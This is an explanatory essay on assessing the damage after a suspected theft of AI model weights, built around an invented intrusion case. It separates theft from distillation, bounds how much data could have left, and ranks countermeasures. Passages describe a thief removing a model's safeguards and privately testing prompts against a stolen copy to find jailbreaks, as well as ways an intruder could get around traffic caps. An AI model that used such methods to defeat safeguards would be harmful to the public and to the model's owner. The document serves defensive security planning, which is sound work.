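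None of these allegations is about stolen weights. Distillation is a normal technique that companies use on their own models, as both Anthropic and the agencies acknowledge. It can give a rival some of a model's abilities, usually the ones its queries targeted. A thief with the weights has all of the model's abilities and can remove its safeguards. A damage assessment that called both "theft of the model" would badly overstate the harm from distillation.

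### What account logs can add

A resemblance between Kimi-K3 and Claude could not have shown whether Moonshot had distilled Claude, because shared training data might also have produced it. Account logs record the questions and answers, along with times, payments and network addresses. Shared training data could not explain a group of linked accounts asking millions of questions designed to draw out a model's reasoning.

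A single account may look ordinary in the logs, because Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The pattern becomes clear only when someone connects the accounts. Resellers make this harder by mixing a distiller's requests with those of ordinary customers. The logs also prove only that someone collected the answers, not that they trained a model on them. The strongest case would combine logs showing which answers the accounts received with tests showing that the rival's next model had learned them.

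The September advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful for training. The owner could also give one group of accounts a harmless but distinctive answer that nobody else received. If the rival's model later repeated that answer, it would connect those accounts to the model.

Account logs also help a company that suspects a rival of stealing its weights. Suppose the rival's model closely resembles the company's, and the logs show that the rival asked the company's model ten million questions. The company might expect such a resemblance 90 per cent of the time if the rival had the weights, and 80 per cent of the time if it had only the model's answers. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so the resemblance is almost no evidence of theft. The resemblance is stronger evidence if the logs show no such questioning, though the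 rival may have asked its questions through resellers.

### A stolen model that nobody releases

All of these tests require access to the suspect model, or at least to some text it has produced. A company that stole weights to compete for customers would eventually have to offer them a product. An intelligence service could use the model privately for years to write malicious software or translate intercepted messages, without ever letting an outsider query it.

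A search that finds no copy is therefore weak evidence that nobody took the weights. Suppose a company estimates that the probability of theft is 50 per cent, that one thief in ten would release a model built on the stolen weights, and that its own tests would detect such a model 95 per cent of the time. If the weights had been stolen, a thorough search would still find nothing about 90 per cent of the time, so finding no match lowers the probability of theft only from 50 to about 48 per cent.

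Even examining a rival's released model may not reveal a theft. A thief could keep the stolen model private and train another model on its answers. The new model's weights would not match the owner's, and the owner's account logs would have no record of the queries because the thief ran the stolen model on its own machines. The test for training order might still detect a connection, but it could not distinguish this from ordinary distillation.

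## Carrying out a damage assessment for a suspected theft of model weights

A company that finds an intruder near its weights has to make its decisions before a rival releases a model it can test. The methods agencies developed for lost documents and cipher keys are a good starting point, but weights differ from both.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a partial copy of a model's weights is worth far less than a full one, which seems right. A model passes each question through its layers in turn, so an intruder who copies 12 per cent of a weights file is missing most of the layers and usually has nothing that works. Copying 12 per cent of a document archive, by contrast, yields about 12 per cent of the documents, perhaps including the most valuable one. A fragment of the weights may still reveal something about the model's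 design, and the intruder can come back for the rest.

A stolen copy of a model works just as well after the company releases a new model. By contrast, an agency that loses a cipher key can issue a new one, and the old key then opens only old messages. The stolen copy does become less valuable to a competitor as better models appear, often within months, but the owner may see no sign of its use in the meantime.

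### What the published guidance covers

Most published work is about preventing theft. RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of protection against them, but excludes planning for the harm after a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extended that work to research methods in July 2026. They don't estimate how much damage a particular theft would do.

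The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists the theft of weights as an incident. It tells responders to make forensic copies before they contain an intrusion, to record who handles the evidence, and to estimate the scope. But none of its six sample response plans covers the theft of weights. They cover poisoned data, manipulated prompts, tampering with a model's memory and the abuse of cloud credentials. Its example of model theft is someone reverse-engineering a chatbot to imitate its behaviour, which is closer to distillation. The details it recommends logging are mainly prompts, answers and the tools a model used, and these alone would not show how many bytes had left a storage server.

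Directive 732 asks for the right kind of estimate, but it applies to classified intelligence and gives no method. The procedure below is therefore a proposal built from the earlier cases, and nobody has tested it on a real theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. (The leaked models that RAND counted, from Meta and Mistral, appeared online, so nobody had to guess whether a copy existed.)

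### Preserving evidence and listing the copies

In this invented example, an AI developer finds an intruder's program on a storage server in early June. The server holds a 1-terabyte file with the weights of the company's best released model. The intruder used a stolen administrator account from 2 to 12 March, and the server's file and traffic records for those 11 days are missing. The records from before and after that period look normal. The account also connected once, for four minutes, to a second server that holds training code and research notes.

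Before anyone cleans the first server, the company should copy that server's disk, memory and remaining logs. It should also ask its network provider and cloud host to keep their records, which may soon be deleted. In the case of Britain's budget forecast, the fuller logs came from an outside firm that the first investigators had not asked.

The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends keeping copies of the model's weights as evidence. This makes sense if someone may have altered the model, but SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can copy weights without changing the original file. For a suspected theft, a digest of the file is normally enough to show later whether it has changed. An extra copy could itself be stolen, and RAND lists less secure copies among the ways an attacker can get around a company's main defences.

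Next, the company lists every place where it stores the weights. The list should include backups, earlier versions saved during training, smaller versions that are cheaper to run, copies on researchers' machines, and copies held by cloud partners. For each copy, the company records its size, who could read it, how fast data could leave, and which logs survive. An incomplete inventory can make the upper bound too low, as the Navy's mistake about the keys aboard the *Pueblo* shows.

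The list should also include what a thief would need to run each copy. If the file is encrypted and the key is on hardware the intruder never reached, the copy may be useless. Otherwise the thief needs suitable chips, details of the model's architecture, and software that converts text into tokens. The cost of running the model is unlikely to stop a thief. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model like GPT-4 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1 million would pay for at least 200 billion tokens.

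### How much could have left

The most data a thief could have sent out over the network is the speed of the outgoing link multiplied by the time available. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying a terabyte of weights at 100 megabits per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. If the company had capped the server's outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, the same copy would have taken about 93 days.

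| Outgoing link | Time for a full copy | Most that could leave in 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11.9 terabytes, or almost 12 full copies |
| Capped at 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 119 gigabytes, or 12 per cent of one copy |

On the faster link, the calculation rules out nothing, because the intruder had 264 hours and needed only 22 to copy the weights. The cap is a simple precaution that lets the assessment rule out an ordinary full copy over that link. It works because weights are so large, but it would be less useful for ordinary documents, since millions of them could fit in the same 119 gigabytes.

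Assessors should try to disprove this bound before relying on it. The intruder had an administrator's account, so assessors should check whether that account could have removed the cap and later restored it. They should also check whether the server had a second connection, perhaps for backups, and whether anyone could have carried a drive out. If the inventory shows another copy on a research machine with no cap, and the account could read it, the first row of the table applies again.

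A limit of 12 per cent of the bytes does not by itself rule out a usable copy, because in tests on small models, Brown and colleagues shrank the weights about 16-fold with little loss of ability. The limit makes a full theft much less likely, but the assessors can't give it a probability of zero.

The network provider's billing records might narrow the range further. If the site normally sends between 40 and 41 terabytes a month and sent 40.2 in March, the intruder probably did not take the whole file several times, but might have taken it once. If monthly traffic normally varies by 10 terabytes, the records won't help.

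### Scenarios and their probabilities

The four possible scenarios are no theft, a partial copy, a full copy, and a full copy together with the code and research notes. The last needs to be assessed separately because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, weights give a thief a model to use at once, while research methods can improve several generations of the thief's own models.

Assessors have to estimate the probabilities largely by judgement, because there is no public record of confirmed thefts from which to calculate how often intruders take weights. The lack of such a record is only weak evidence that these thefts are rare. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

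The company therefore asks several people, including an outside investigator, to write down their estimates and reasons separately before discussing them. Criminals often use the intruder's program to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. This makes theft of the weights less likely, though a spy might choose such a program to make theft seem unlikely. The four-minute connection to the second server was long enough to copy some notes. The group's central estimates follow.

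| Scenario | 100-megabit link | 1-megabit cap |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 70% | 75% |
| Partial copy | 5% | 22% |
| Full copy | 20% | 2% |
| Full copy with code and notes | 5% | 1% |
| Any full copy (range of estimates) | 25% (12–40%) | 3% (2–6%) |

The cap moves most of the probability from a full copy to a partial one. It hardly changes the chance that the intruder tried to take something, so the two columns are almost the same on whether there was a theft. For most decisions the last row matters more. A fuller table would include a fifth scenario, in which the intruder took the notes but no weights. The company would need to consider that scenario when making decisions about its research, though not about the model.

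### A rival's gain in time

A full copy of the weights could harm the company and the public in several ways. Most obviously, a competitor could get a model that would otherwise have taken it months to build. Assessors can value this head start much as courts do in trade secret cases.

In March the company's lead is worth $50 million a month. The company expects that value to fall steadily to nothing by September, when competitors should have models as good, for a total of $150 million. By early June, when the company finds the intruder, the lead is worth $25 million a month and has three months left, so its remaining value is $37.5 million. If a rival did get the model in March, three quarters of the $150 million loss has already happened and can no longer be prevented.

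The other approach is to estimate what a thief saved in development costs, which also depends on the date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that from 2012 to 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continued and chip prices stayed the same, matching a model that took $400 million of computing to train would cost $200 million eight months later and $100 million after 16 months. A rival that was going to wait anyway saves only what the computing would have cost at the later date.

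Assessors should also subtract whatever a rival could have gained without breaking in. If distillation would have brought the rival to within two months of the company's model, the theft saved the rival only two months.

In the East German study, stolen information helped most in industries that were already close to the Western level. Stolen weights may instead help a developer that is far behind more than one that is nearly level, because nobody has to understand a model to run it. The research notes fit the East German pattern better, since using them takes computing power, data and skilled staff. A criminal gang would gain little from the notes, while a leading developer might use them for years. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some methods keep their advantage for only weeks.

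These estimates would be much too low for a model that the company had not released because it was using it to automate its own research. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column, argues that stealing such a model could help Chinese developers build the next generation. The thief would then be able to make faster progress, and the copy might still have value after six months.

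### Misuse without safeguards

A company can refuse dangerous requests to its deployed model, filter the answers and close the accounts of people who keep asking, but none of these measures restrict someone running a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the risks of stolen weights to those of models that anyone can download, except that stolen models may have none of the mitigations. A column in The Cipher Brief predicts that stolen models could help Chinese hackers write malware that evades detection and find unknown flaws in the software that runs American infrastructure. This is plausible, but the column doesn't estimate how much a stolen model would help hackers who are already capable.

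Assessors need to estimate how much more the thief can do with the stolen model, with its safeguards off, than with the best downloadable model. The company may have tested its model without safeguards before release. If a downloadable model is nearly as good at finding software flaws, the theft adds little danger. If the company's model is far ahead, the danger lasts until downloadable models catch up or people fix the flaws it can find. The company's next release doesn't reduce this danger, although it may eliminate the stolen copy's commercial value.

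Most of the victims would have no connection to the company, so an assessment based on its own finances would miss most of the loss. In the invented case, the assessors think that misuse of a full copy could cost the public about $1 billion, and that fixing software flaws in advance would avert $400 million of it. Either figure could be wrong by more than a factor of two or three. The assessors can instead calculate how much loss a measure must avert to justify its cost. If fixing the flaws costs $6 million and the chance that a full copy was taken is 3 per cent, the work must avert more than $200 million of the loss from a full copy. People who disagree about the $400 million estimate may still agree that the true figure is above $200 million. If the chance is 25 per cent, the threshold falls to $24 million.

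### Study of the copy

A thief can also use the copy to learn how to attack the model that customers still use. SecurityWeek gives the example of a model that detects financial fraud. Someone with its weights could study how it recognises fraud and then commit fraud that it misses. With a chatbot, the thief could try millions of prompts in private to find ones that defeat its safeguards, and the company would see only those later used on its own service.

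Investigators can check account logs for signs that an attacker has practised on a stolen copy of the model. People who attack a deployed model usually fail many times first, and the logs record those failures. A complicated attack that works at the first attempt, from an account with no earlier failures, might have come from someone who practised on a copy. The attacker might also have practised through other accounts or bought the prompt from somebody else, so one case is weak evidence, but several in a month would be worth investigating.

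This harm mostly ends when the company retires the model, unless the attacks also work on its successor. The company estimates the harm at $80 million over the model's remaining life.

### Choosing the measures

Because the intrusion is certain, the company should close the way in, replace every password and key the account could reach, and protect its next model better, whether or not the intruder took the weights. For any other measure, it can use the threshold rule, under which the measure is worth buying if the probability of a full copy exceeds the measure's cost divided by the loss it would avert.

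| Measure | Harm it limits | Cost | Loss averted | Threshold | 100-megabit link (12–40%) | 1-megabit cap (2–6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the government and other developers in confidence | Misuse | $1 million | $100 million | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Use the model to find software flaws and get them fixed | Misuse | $6 million | $400 million | 1.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Add new filters to the deployed model | Study of the copy | $4 million | $80 million | 5% | Yes | Undecided |
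| Help power and water companies strengthen their defences | Misuse | $30 million | $300 million | 10% | Yes | No |
| Release the next model early | Rival's gain | $30 million | $37.5 million at most | 80% | No | No |
| Withdraw the deployed model | Study of the copy | $200 million | $80 million | None | No | No |

With the 100-megabit link, the company takes the first four measures and spends $41 million, even though the assessors think it more likely than not that nobody took anything. With the cap, it takes the first two and spends $7 million. The first two are worth taking at a low probability of theft because they are cheap and do some good even if there was no theft. For example, a software flaw that the model can find is worth fixing either way, because another model will probably find it soon.

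In the capped case, only the decision about the filters needs more evidence. The filters are justified if the probability that a full copy exists is above 5 per cent, and the estimated range is 2 to 6 per cent. At the central estimate of 3 per cent, the company should decline them, but it should be willing to pay up to about $2.3 million to find out for certain whether a full copy exists. Checking whether anyone changed the cap in March would take a few days, cost far less and might settle the question.

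Releasing the next model early helps little when most of the lead is already gone, and rushing the safety tests could cause new harm. Withdrawing the deployed model would cause a greater loss than it would prevent, so it would be a mistake in this example even if the theft were certain. It also wouldn't stop the thief from running the stolen copy.

A case similar to a withdrawal occurred in June 2026, although the suspicion concerned access to a model, not stolen weights. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company complied by switching off both models for every customer. Citing one unnamed person, Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that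 officials acted partly because they suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) treated that report as unconfirmed. Switching off a model stops an unwelcome user who reaches it through the company's own service, but a user who had copied the weights could still run the model after every customer had lost access.

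### Silence and dates for revision

Months without any sign of a stolen copy may be only weak evidence that the weights were not stolen. Suppose that assessors put the probability of theft at 10 per cent, and that even after a real theft there would be an 80 per cent chance of hearing nothing for a year. If nobody took the weights, they would certainly hear nothing. The odds of theft start at 10 to 90, and a year of silence changes them to 8 to 90. This lowers the probability of theft by less than a fifth, to about 8 per cent.

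A second year with no sign of a stolen copy would lower the estimate to between 6 and 7 per cent if the two years were independent, but they probably aren't. A thief who kept a copy private for one year is likely to keep it private for another, so the second year should be weaker evidence against a theft than the first.

Applying the same reasoning to the invented case lowers the central estimate from 25 per cent to 21 per cent on the faster link, and from 3 per cent to 2.4 per cent in the capped case. Neither change would alter a decision in the table. The assessors should therefore plan to revise their work when something informative happens, and set review dates mainly as reminders.

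The company could review the estimate after 30 days, when the network provider's records should have arrived, and every 90 days after that. It should reopen the assessment at once if investigators find one of the intruder's servers, if a rival's model matches its own in a fingerprint test, if attacks on its model start to succeed at the first attempt, or if someone discovers a copy of the weights that the inventory omitted. It should also update the assessment when the risk falls. When a free model becomes as capable as the stolen one, the company can stop paying for measures against misuse of the copy. When it retires the old model, it can stop worrying about people studying the copy to find attacks, except those that still work on the successor.

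The probability of theft and the harm from it can move in opposite directions. Three years later, investigators might prove that the intruder took everything, but by then the model might be so old that hardly anyone wants it. The company should record both changes. The proof would still matter for the next assessment, because it would show that the original estimate of 3 or 25 per cent was too low in this case.

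### Outside review

Under Directive 732, everyone affected by a compromise reviews the draft assessment for factual accuracy before it is final (at ODNI, the counterintelligence chief is responsible for arranging this). A company can likewise ask its cloud provider and the staff who ran the server to review its draft. They are likely to spot a forgotten backup or a wrong link speed. But they may have made the mistakes that let the intruder in, so they shouldn't be the only reviewers.

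The company also needs people with no stake in the result to check its assessment, as David Jeremiah's panel checked the American government's assessment of Chinese espionage. The reviewers should include an intrusion investigator and someone who has trained large models, because few people can judge both the traffic records and the usefulness of a partial copy. They need to see the original evidence rather than a summary of it, because a briefing misled the FBI about the W-88 warhead.

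Reviewers should write down their own probabilities before they see the company's. They don't need a copy of the weights, and giving them one would create another place the weights could be stolen from. The government may have to supply or approve the reviewers if the evidence includes classified intelligence about the intruder.

### A model finding

Sorted into the categories that Robert Walpole's team used for Chinese espionage, a finding for the capped case might read:

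> The company knows that an intruder controlled an account that could read the weights from 2 to 12 March, and that a cap on outgoing traffic was in place before and after those dates. If the cap stayed in place throughout, the intruder could have sent out at most 119 gigabytes, or 12 per cent of the weights file, over the network. The company does not know whether the intruder copied anything or briefly lifted the cap, and expects the network provider's records to help answer both questions by 15 July. It cannot know from the evidence within its reach whether someone is running a copy on private machines. It judges that there is a 2 to 6 per cent chance that someone holds a usable full copy. Its confidence in that judgement is moderate because it has a complete list of copies but no traffic records for the 11 days. It speculates that an intruder who failed to get the whole file would try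 again and would look first for a less protected copy.

For the faster link, the second sentence would be that the intruder had time to take the whole file, the range would be 12 to 40 per cent, and the rest would barely change.

### Signs of a bad assessment

Readers who can't check the evidence can still look for warning signs. The most common is probably the phrase "no evidence of exfiltration" with no indication of whether the company had equipment running that would have recorded it. A bound on how much data left is nearly as bad if it comes without a list of stored copies, because it may cover only the best-protected copy and not the one on a researcher's machine.

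An estimate of harm is suspect if it equals the cost of training the model. Training cost is easy to find and sounds authoritative, but it is at most what a competitor saved. It is unrelated to what a criminal could do with the model, and it doesn't fall as the model ages. A single total for all the harm is also suspect, because it doesn't show which part a measure would reduce. Someone might then withdraw a product to prevent misuse of a stolen copy, which the withdrawal can't affect.

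An assessor who uses "theft" for access or distillation as well as for copying the weights file has probably mixed up the evidence.

The last step is to check whether any new fact could change the conclusion. If the assessors treat a year without further signs of theft as proof that the weights are safe, but would have treated a rival's good model as proof of theft, they probably chose their conclusion before weighing the evidence. The same is probably true if they set no date for revising the assessment, particularly if they also ran the server.
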